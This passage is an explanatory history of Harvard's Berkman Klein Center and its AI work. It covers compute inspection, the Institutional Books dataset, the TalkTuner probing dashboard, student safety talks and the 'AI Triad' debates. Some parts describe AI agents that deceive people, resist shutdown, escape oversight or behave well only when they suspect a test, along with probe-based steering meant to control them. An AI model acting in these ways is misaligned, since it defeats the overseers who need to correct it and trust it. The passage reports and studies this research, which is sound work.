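Inspectors would need to see only a sample of the chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and secretly uses about 3,800 of them for 30 days, enough for a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the probability that a chip in the run has saved at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 percent. The probability that a chip picked at random holds evidence is therefore 0.038 × 0.95, or about 0.036. After *n* inspections, the probability of having missed the run is (1 − 0.036)ⁿ, so about 63 inspections every 30 days would give a 90 percent chance of catching the company.

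Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch runs of this size worldwide, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips and rises as chips become faster or more numerous. He acknowledged that nobody had a secure way to prove that a transcript was genuine, or a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling.

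Zittrain was "deeply skeptical" of compute regulation. He feared that if it worked, it would give the state too much power to watch private technology. He also doubted that it would work, because other kinds of hardware would appear and developers could spread training across many scattered machines, so the "dragnet" would have to grow to match. It would not address harm from existing models, or the fine-tuning of open models, which takes far less computing than training from scratch.

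Shavit had already conceded this last point. He wrote that people could copy a finished model undetectably, and that policing its use through hardware would mean surveilling citizens' own computers, which he called "highly unacceptable". His system therefore covers only data centers, so Zittrain's fear of surveillance is strongest if frontier training moves out of the big data centers, as he predicted. By late 2026 it largely had not.

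They disagreed more about which risks matter most than about the mechanism. Zittrain conceded that tracking chips "might work for special risks" from the most powerful models, and wondered whether that meant superintelligence. People who most fear those risks can accept nearly all his criticisms and still want the inspectors.

### The Institutional Data Initiative

The most concrete work on openness to come out of the center is the Institutional Data Initiative, which focuses on training data. The initiative belongs to the Harvard Law School Library, which Zittrain directs. The center helped incubate it, and its executive director, Greg Leppert, also appears on the center's staff list. Microsoft and OpenAI support the initiative, and Zittrain disclosed OpenAI's support in his article about the ChatGPT filter.

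The initiative released its first dataset in June 2025. According to *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025), the dataset contains 983,004 books and other bound volumes that Google scanned at Harvard Library from 2006 onward. The text totals 242 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. English accounts for 44 percent of the text detected in the full scanned collection, German for 17 percent and French for 14 percent. About 60 percent of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920, and the largest subjects are literature, law, philosophy and religion, and science.

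To turn the old books into training data, the team retrieved the scans and Google's machine-read text, then checked each volume's copyright status in the database of HathiTrust, a shared digital library. They recorded languages, subjects and scan quality, and flagged 41,366 likely duplicates without deleting them. Then they repaired the text, because scanning splits words at the ends of lines and leaves page numbers in the middle of sentences.

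To repair the text, the team had a language model label 235,168 sample lines as headings, parts of paragraphs, page numbers and so on. The team then trained a small program on those labels and used it, with fixed rules, to reassemble the text in the five most common languages. The program matched the labels only 71 percent of the time, so publishing the original text alongside the repaired version was sensible. A follow-up release, *Institutional Books* (2026), divides the text into sentences and sections by topic and contains 217 billion tokens.

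Leppert wrote in the Berkman Klein Center magazine that he expected open data to let more diverse groups build models, and that it "holds the key to safe and transparent AI systems". The first claim is partly right. Google already had its own scans, so publishing the books narrows one gap between it and other developers. But Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, some sixty times as many as the books contain, and few small developers could afford the chips for that. The first release also came under a noncommercial license, although the center had promised access for smaller AI companies. Cargnelutti and colleagues described these terms as a starting point. If the initiative loosens them, the largest companies will benefit too, and they have the most computing power to use the books. Zittrain's subsidized computing would probably do more to distribute power more widely.

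The claim about safety is weaker. Well-documented data can help outsiders trace the sources of a model's errors and biases, which matters for a collection that, as its compilers warn, contains racist, sexist and colonial language. Outsiders can learn much less from the data about whether a model will deceive its users or help an attacker, because that also depends on later training and on what people connect the model to.

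### "The Wolves Closest to the Sled"

The same magazine has a feature on the most imminent problems with AI, "The Wolves Closest to the Sled". Center staff wrote the introduction and invited six people to name a problem that society was not ready for:

- Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, expected sudden job losses, for instance among illustrators and paralegals, and anger from American workers.
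- Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Emerson Collective, worried about surveillance by the cameras on self-driving cars.
- Tom Graham, head of the synthetic video company Metaphysic, feared that invented stories on TikTok would fill young people's heads with false facts.
- Asmau Ahmed, a former Google X executive, named strain on the electricity grid and training data that comes from too few kinds of people.
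- Joshua Joseph, then a fellow of the center, thought AI agents were so unreliable that people would give up on them.
- Rumman Chowdhury, about to return as a fellow, expected disinformation from armies of bots with convincing histories.

None of the six contributors named loss of control, or any other route to mass death. Ahmed came closest with the phrase "existential risk", which she used for AI that amplifies inequality. This is better evidence about the editors than about the contributors, who were answering a question about the present. The introduction opens with Arnold Schwarzenegger and a "Terminator-esque future", then moves on to problems it presents as more real. Most of the six were technology executives, and none was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. The center was aware of the subject, since Zittrain's interview, which begins on the next page, discusses models that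 might copy themselves and escape oversight.

Joseph's answer became outdated fastest. He called agents "too brittle" after Google's new research tool would not draft a syllabus for his class, and he doubted that more computing power and better data would solve such problems. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Joseph's subject had also changed. Farrar (2026) interviewed him in *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* about how society can live alongside self-governing agents. Zittrain had said in his own interview that AI designs might "have plateaued for a bit". Capabilities kept rising quickly, so his July essay looks better than his caution in December.

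Chowdhury's prediction about bots was for the next presidential election, in 2028, so it is too early to judge.

### Two series with safety students

In November 2024 the center held ten sessions with Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, a group for students who want to reduce the risks from advanced AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *BKC x AISST Event Series* (2024) describes the talks as student-led and invites students to explore careers in AI governance. It does not name the organizers, so it does not show which students worked in both groups.

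About half the sessions dealt with frontier models or large-scale harm. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reviewed the AI threats that Congress was discussing, from deepfakes to weapons of mass destruction. He ended with the case for laws against AI takeover, a subject that had not appeared in Berkman Klein's listed program before ChatGPT. Kwamina Orleans-Pobee described how the UK AI Safety Institute studies frontier systems. A panel from Yale and RAND asked when developers should pay for large-scale harm, and Jeff Alstott discussed international competition and security.

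Zac Hatfield-Dodds presented Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy is an if-then rule that the company wrote for itself, and its later history shows the weakness of such rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

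The other five speakers covered general principles of AI governance (Kendrea Beers), what is at stake in it (Julia Bossmann), open-source AI (Elizabeth Seger) and AI agents (Alan Chan and Noam Kolt).

The five sessions in spring 2025 were much closer to the center's usual interests. The titles and summaries in the Berkman Klein Center's *BKC x AISST Event Series* (2025) do not mention catastrophe or loss of control. James Boyle, a law professor who helped found Creative Commons, asked what would happen to the idea of a person if machines made credible claims to consciousness. Peter Salib argued that the American constitution does not protect AI outputs as anyone's speech, which would make it easier to regulate dangerous ones. Joel Burke drew lessons from Estonia's digital government. Bill Drexel spoke about AI diplomacy between the United States and China. The listing mistakenly prints Salib's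 summary under Drexel's name, so Drexel's talk may have covered catastrophic risk more than the listing shows.

Speakers in both series discussed AI agents. In November, Chan asked how to manage the new risks they pose. In March, Rory Van Loo asked how the law could support them, because established companies had used lawsuits and their control of data to keep shopping assistants away from customers. Zittrain had made both arguments. He wanted to label and limit agents, but he also told his interviewer that an agent could search every shop for a lower price and make Amazon work harder for its customers.

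## 2025 and after: new leaders, in-house AI research and the three-camp debate

### New leaders

The center announced no permanent executive director for about two years after Sylvan became interim director in June 2023. In October 2023 it hired a managing director, Tara Kripowicz, from an administrative post at Harvard Law School. Zittrain said he was delighted to have her "lead us", but the announcement does not mention the executive director post (Berkman Klein Center, 2023). The *2024-2025 Update* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025) lists an article on the center's next chapter by Kripowicz and Rebecca Rinkevich, who ran the center's institutes, and names nobody as executive director. Kripowicz and Zittrain probably did most of the executive director's work between them.

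Alex Pascal took over at the Berkman Klein Center in late July 2025. He had worked on AI and social media policy in the Biden White House and on the National Security Council staff under President Obama, and the center recruited him from the Harvard Kennedy School. It also put Meg Marco, a former ProPublica and WIRED editor already on its staff, in charge of the Applied Social Media Lab. The center's report on 2025 credits Pascal with "new direction, energy, and focus", a claim that is hard to check.

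The Berkman Klein Center appointed Joshua Joseph as its first Chief AI Scientist. It asked him to build up the center's own AI research, measure and guide the agency of AI systems, and develop benchmarks that test something other than "intelligence".

At the end of 2024, Joseph called AI agents "too brittle". The next spring he, Zittrain and Jordi Weinstock taught a law course on agents and had an agent order cookies for the class. Joseph had to step in when it tried to send them to Portugal. By January 2026, Joseph (2026) thought the best coding agents wrote and shipped code better than most junior engineers he had worked with, although they still needed a lot of supervision.

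### TalkTuner

Joseph's research on agency borrows its method from TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows what a chatbot has inferred about the person using it. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, computer scientists at Harvard and faculty associates of the center, led the team that built it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, described how it works on Llama 2, an open model from Meta:

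1. The team had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users whose age, gender, education or social class it had specified in advance.
2. Each layer of the chatbot turns the text into a list of 5,120 numbers. The team added the phrase "I think the age of this user is" to a conversation and trained a small classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers at the end of the phrase. The probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. At the best layer, the probes picked the right label in 94 to 98 percent of conversations they had not seen.
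3. To change the guess, the team trained a second set of probes on the numbers at the end of the user's last message. Their weights give a direction *v*, for example from "poorer" to "richer". Adding 8*v* to the numbers in ten of the layers makes the chatbot answer as though the user were richer.
4. The dashboard displays each guess with a percentage beside the chat. A user who clicks on "male" fixes that guess and gets a new answer.

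A probe can detect a pattern that has no effect on the chatbot's answers, so the team tested whether the patterns it had found did affect them. For each trait, it wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on the user, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each with the trait set to opposite values. GPT-4 matched the answers to the settings correctly in 93 to 100 percent of cases. Some effects were troubling. The chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights when the user was set to low social class.

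Nineteen people then used the chatbot to choose a party outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise program. They used it without the dashboard, with the dashboard, and with the dashboard and its controls. After six turns, the chatbot's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time. Over the whole conversation, the guesses were right more often for men (70 percent) than for women (59 percent). Nearly half the participants found biased answers. When one man set his social class to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day Maldives trip to eight days, and three people got more detailed answers when the chatbot treated them as men. Participants rated their wish to see the chatbot's guesses at 6.1 out of 7 on average.

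These results come from a small, highly educated group and a single model. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had guessed correctly about them. That could mislead them, because a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly may still give bad advice.

Viégas and Wattenberg spoke about the work at the center in March 2025 and later led a workshop there with Zittrain on its policy implications. According to the center, workshop participants asked where transparency might do more harm than good, by reinforcing bias or enabling misuse. The user study includes examples of both. One man who kept getting suggestions for dresses would have welcomed the male stereotype, and three participants in the study worried that advertisers could use the same guesses. The center did not report any conclusions from the workshop.

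TalkTuner also shows that the two AI communities overlap. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, helped pay for the tool, which exposed gender and class bias.

### Measuring and limiting agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, proposed to do for agency what TalkTuner does for age and gender. Seán Boddy, like Joseph, worked at the center. They wanted to reduce the danger of agents that deceive people, resist shutdown or escape control, without giving up agents altogether. They divided agency into three parts:

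- **Preference rigidity** is how far a system keeps the same preferences whatever the task requires.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking a person.
- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles, changing its methods if necessary.

Each part would have a slider from −1 to 1. As the agent worked, a probe would measure the current level from the model's internal numbers, *h*. A controller would add *αv* to *h*, where *v* is a direction, and adjust *α* until the measured level matched the slider. An agent running a power grid might get high persistence but little independence. A research assistant could have more independence, as long as its preferences stayed flexible enough for it to be redirected.

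Boddy and Joseph argued that probes would be harder to fool than a test of behavior, because an agent can act well when it suspects a test. That holds only if the probes measure agency and not something that accompanies it. Chen and colleagues could specify a fictional user's age in advance, but it is much less obvious how to label a conversation as 0.4 for persistence. Agency may also be hard to separate from intelligence. An agent needs skill to find a way around an obstacle, so an incompetent agent could look like one that gives up easily. The sliders would also control one agent at a time, while the runaway book prices in Zittrain's example came from two sellers' rules reacting to each other.

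With a reliable scale, regulators could require tests before release, as they require crash tests for cars, and set lower limits for agents in sensitive work. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency. Governments could ban development above a fixed ceiling if it posed an existential risk. Such a ceiling would apply to how a system behaves rather than to the chips used to train it, which are the target of the compute regulation Zittrain distrusted. But inspectors would need access to the model's internals, and anyone who downloaded an open model could remove the sliders.

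Boddy and Joseph ran no experiments. In January 2026 Joseph said the agency work was continuing, alongside a project to detect whether a model was following its user's instructions or ones its maker had trained into it. The second project could provide a way to test Zittrain's duty of loyalty. The center's report on 2025 lists the new benchmarks among the efforts Joseph had launched but gives no results.

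### Software for public discussion

The center had more experience building software for social media. In 2021 Zittrain and the computer scientist James Mickens started the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, a three-year program that brought in visiting scholars to study online platforms. One worked on replacing Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Another studied Community Notes, the system on X that favors corrections approved by people who usually disagree. Nearly 40 scholars and practitioners had taken part by the time the institute closed in 2025.

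Mickens thought policy advice was ineffective if nobody could implement it, and he and Zittrain wanted more engineers involved. The Applied Social Media Lab grew out of the institute in October 2023. Shah (2023) reported in *Berkman Klein Center Announces Applied Social Media Lab, Funded Through Eight-Figure Donation* that the money came from the billionaire Frank McCourt and his nonprofit, Project Liberty. Rinkevich told the paper that the specifics were not yet settled. Jonathan Bellack, a veteran product manager, became senior director in March 2024, and the lab ran as a two-year project from that June.

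The lab's two main discussion tools came from its law professors. Lawrence Lessig led Frankly, an open-source video platform that structures discussions so they can run without a trained facilitator. Charles Nesson led Nymspace, where members of a class or other closed group post under pseudonyms, so a student can try out an unpopular opinion without attaching her name to it.

Some of the newer tools used AI. In April 2025 a lab fellow introduced CLR:SKY, which the Berkman Klein Center's *News* page describes as an AI "civility overlay" for the social network Bluesky. The center's separate incubator funded a postgraduate's experiment with "surprising validators", people who endorse a view that their own side usually rejects. The experiment would use generative AI to find these validators' posts and put them in people's feeds before the 2024 election, to test whether this reduced polarization.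 The center described the design but did not report an outcome.

There is little evidence that Nymspace or Frankly improves discussion. The Berkman Klein Center counted over 300 Nymspace users in 2024. For Frankly it counted 73,467 lines of code, which measure effort rather than benefit. In December 2025 the center said Frankly had been at the center of "timely national conversations", but that describes its use, not whether it made those conversations better. A fairly simple experiment could help by randomly assigning groups to Frankly or an ordinary video call, then comparing how well participants understand their opponents afterwards.

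The Applied Social Media Lab had defined success as producing at least one "home run" that would significantly change the future of social media and building a lasting community of technologists. The lab closed its experimental phase in June 2026 and called the phase a success. Several projects continue, but none is clearly a "home run".

### The AI Triad

In 2025 the center turned to disagreement over AI itself. Zittrain coined the name "AI Triad" for the camps in that dispute, according to Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*. The center adopted it, and the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad* page defines the camps:

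- **Accelerationists** see AI as a force for human progress, innovation and economic growth.
- **Safetyists** warn that rapid development could create existential risks faster than people can learn to control them.
- **Skeptics** reject both salvation and doomsday stories, and focus on how AI worsens existing social and economic inequality.

On November 5, 2025, Zittrain moderated a debate with one speaker for each camp. He began by asking the audience to hum for the position they favored, a method internet engineers use to gauge agreement. Alma Mater's *AI Triad* describes the event in detail.

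Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, spoke for the accelerationists. He suggested that AI might begin an "intelligence age" by automating mental work as engines had automated physical work. Economic growth was very slow in the Stone Age and sped up with agriculture and again with industrialization, so he speculated that it might now reach 20 percent a year, which would double an economy in less than four years. But two earlier jumps are a small sample, and growth in the richest countries has not sped up over the last half century. Crawford's prediction also depends on people managing AI well, which leaves open most of what the other two speakers wanted to discuss.

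Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund agreed with much of this but saw it as a reason for caution. He thought AI might automate mental work within five to ten years, compressing an upheaval like the industrial revolution into a much shorter time. He argued that even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe justified precautions, since nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing. The comparison works if the estimate is roughly right and waiting is possible. Unlike a passenger who stays home, a country that holds back may still be harmed by an accident elsewhere.

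McGrail wanted transparency from the developers of frontier models, outside audits and tests before release, but he did not want heavy-handed regulation yet. Alma Mater reports that he cited California's SB 1047 as a model for a federal law, but he probably meant SB 53, which centers on the transparency he wanted. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "transformational" because it takes for granted where AI is going. She said the present path came from a decade in which a few companies had gained power, and that these companies now equated progress with scale. In her view, this was bad for markets and democracy, and also for national security, because a failure at one company could affect everyone. She asked whether proposed rules might accidentally strengthen the same companies.

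Zittrain asked Kak whether running advanced models on their own machines would help people. She answered that access to a model does not give people a share of the value it produces. She wanted more competition and independent research, and was interested in revisiting the choices researchers faced in 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition system, set off the boom in deep learning.

McGrail agreed that concentrated power was a major threat. He worried that one company might use superintelligent AI to dominate everyone else, and suggested using antitrust law against deals that tie AI developers to their suppliers. But the two camps' remedies can conflict. Breaking up a dominant company may add competitors to the race that McGrail feared, and fixing that would require some way to make rivals slow down together. Expensive audits may drive out the small companies that Kak wanted, though applying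 the rules only to the largest developers would ease that problem.

### What the triad leaves out

The three camps resemble the three factions that Schneier and Sanders described in 2023, but with accelerationists in place of "warriors", who care most about national security and China. The two groups overlap, but a warrior may want faster AI at home and strict limits on chips sold abroad, a position that "faster or slower" does not describe well. Omitting the warriors is a serious flaw in an account of AI policy, because governments often treat AI as a race between countries.

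Other researchers have divided the debate into almost the same three camps as the center. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared existential risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. Their agreement with the center suggests that the camps are real. But they analyzed manifestos, and the center invited one advocate for each camp. Both methods favor people with clear positions. AI companies that warn of catastrophe while building more powerful systems do not fit neatly into any of the camps.

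The skeptics are the least coherent of the three camps. The Berkman Klein Center's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* page for its 2026 law course on the camps describes them as people who "doubt claims of AI's transformative impact", while the 2025 page defined them mainly by their concern with inequality. Someone can hold either view without the other. AI's rapid progress has made it harder to doubt that the technology will change much, but it makes Kak's worry about concentrated power more pressing. Putting both views under one label makes it too easy to dismiss her argument because other skeptics misjudged the technology.

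Lam Tran, a former AI safety summer fellow at the center, used the three-camp division to look for allies. She argued that safetyists and skeptics had often blocked each other and left accelerationists unopposed. She saw SB 53 as a compromise because it acknowledged catastrophic risk, protected whistleblowers, and supported public computing. Kak and McGrail's agreement three weeks later fits her argument, although agreement between two speakers does not show that a coalition had formed.

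### The center in 2026

Jeffrey Snover, a retired engineer who invented Microsoft's PowerShell software, became a fellow in spring 2026 to work on a project he calls the AI Triad Rosetta Stone. Snover thinks the camps use words such as "risk" and "harm" so differently that they cannot tell whether they disagree. He planned to survey existing ways of classifying the debate and combine them into one framework, which would sort conflicts into differences over goals, facts and methods. He then planned to test the framework in workshops with people from different fields and publish a toolkit. He also hoped to build a program that colors a document to show how each camp would react to it.

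The sorting could be useful. The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is partly factual, though it sounds like a clash of values, and Hoes and Gilardi tested the factual part with survey experiments. Shared definitions would help less with the dispute over McGrail's 10 percent, because people can understand the number perfectly and still disagree about it. The coloring program would also share the triad's gaps, with no color for someone who thinks mainly about China. Snover reported that, as an early effect, he had weakened or changed every strong opinion he had put to the test. He joked that he might have overestimated how many people want to understand each other.

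The 2026 program was broader than the triad. The law course's speaker series included Tyler Whitmer on suing AI companies to make them safer, and Tim Hwang, who had directed the 2017 AI initiative. The center's *Events* page also lists talks on military AI and the origins of the race between the United States and China, which returned to the warriors' subjects. In April, the economist Tyler Cowen discussed agents and consciousness with Zittrain, and Zoë Hitzig, who had left OpenAI, spoke about AI and concentrated power. In September, the writer Cory Doctorow discussed the hidden human labor behind AI. Sean McGregor, one of the center's newer fellows, studies what insurers would need to know to cover AI systems, a practical question for Boddy and Joseph's proposal.

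In a 2026 interview in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, Pascal said catastrophic risk "warrants serious attention" but received a disproportionate share of it, and he wanted more focus on AI in health care, work, education and relationships. He also rejected the idea that governments must accept superhuman AI as inevitable. He worried more about autonomous agents than other AI products, especially after an incident that year involving a "rogue agent" at OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. He said the center was working on how society could live with such agents and how policymakers and developers could limit their harm.
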